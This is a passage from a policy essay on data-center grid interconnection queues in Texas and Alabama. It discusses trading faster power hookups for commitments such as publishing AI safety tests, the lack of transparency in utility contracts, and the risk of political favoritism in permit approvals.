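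Pomerantz, who runs the Energy and Policy Institute, a utility watchdog, agrees that a move off the grid would be harmful but blames slow utilities. He wants governments to give data centers faster access to the grid if they operate and pay for their power in ways that benefit all customers. He expects investor-owned utilities to fight the idea at least as hard as data center developers would, because it would threaten the utilities' profits.

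The cost of delay suggests that a state could get a lot in such a trade. If it could connect the imagined campus a year early, that would add about $10.6 billion in revenue. A stronger minimum bill or a duty to publish test results would cost far less. Texas already offers a limited version of this trade to customers that accept curtailment.

That offer works because the grid can connect the campus earlier if the campus promises to use less power when the grid is strained. A promise to publish AI safety tests doesn't free any capacity, so to reward it with a faster connection, the state would have to move the campus ahead of another customer or pay for faster construction. If the campus also paid extra for speed, the state could use the money to hire more engineers and build more lines, so that the rest of the queue moved faster too.

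The public also has to be able to check what the company gave in return. Pomerantz describes contracts between Alabama Power and data centers in which the utility blacked out every key term and number. Alabama Power has also proposed that such contracts take effect after 45 days unless regulators reject them. Under this arrangement, customers would know that a data center had been connected but not whether it was covering the costs of serving it.

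Officials who come to rely on commitments made in exchange for faster connections may also be less eager to shorten the queue. If every applicant could get power quickly, companies would have no reason to offer those commitments. Published deadlines for ordinary applicants would limit the temptation to leave the queue long.

### Political favoritism

The same delay that makes companies cooperate also gives politicians a way to reward friends and punish opponents. Texas gives reason for concern, though no proof of abuse. Abbott said in November 2025 that he wanted the state to be an "epicenter of AI development", then ordered the freeze nine months later while running for reelection in a state where data centers had become unpopular. ERCOT said it would approve no large data centers until after the November vote, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will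 Be Done in December*. Hinojosa, then Abbott's opponent, mocked the order by saying the pause "could be for one day". The timing may have been a campaign tactic, but it could as easily have been a real response to public anger, which elected officials are supposed to heed.

When officials can stop a whole industry by letter and restart it without published criteria, outsiders have no good way to tell whether a decision about one project is fair or a favor. The developer of Project Matador renamed its campus after President Trump. Public Citizen's *TCEQ Dismisses Community Concerns* reports that the Texas environmental commission rejected every request from residents to challenge the project's air permits when it approved them. After the September halt ended, the commission quickly approved a major permit for SpaceX, Elon Musk's company, according to Focal News. Neither approval shows favoritism,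 since both projects may have met the ordinary requirements.

ERCOT's plan to keep the names of uncooperative projects confidential makes this even harder. Officials could keep water records or security details private and still publish each project's place in the queue, the decision and the reason for it. A rejected company could then compare its treatment with that of its rivals and appeal.

An election can also change the terms, even when everyone acts honestly. A developer that answered all of Abbott's questions may still face Hinojosa's moratorium in January. If companies expect each new governor to change the terms, they have less reason to make lasting commitments in return for power and more reason to build their own plants. Putting the terms in a statute or signed contract would make them harder to change, but a legislature could still rewrite the rules for the next project.
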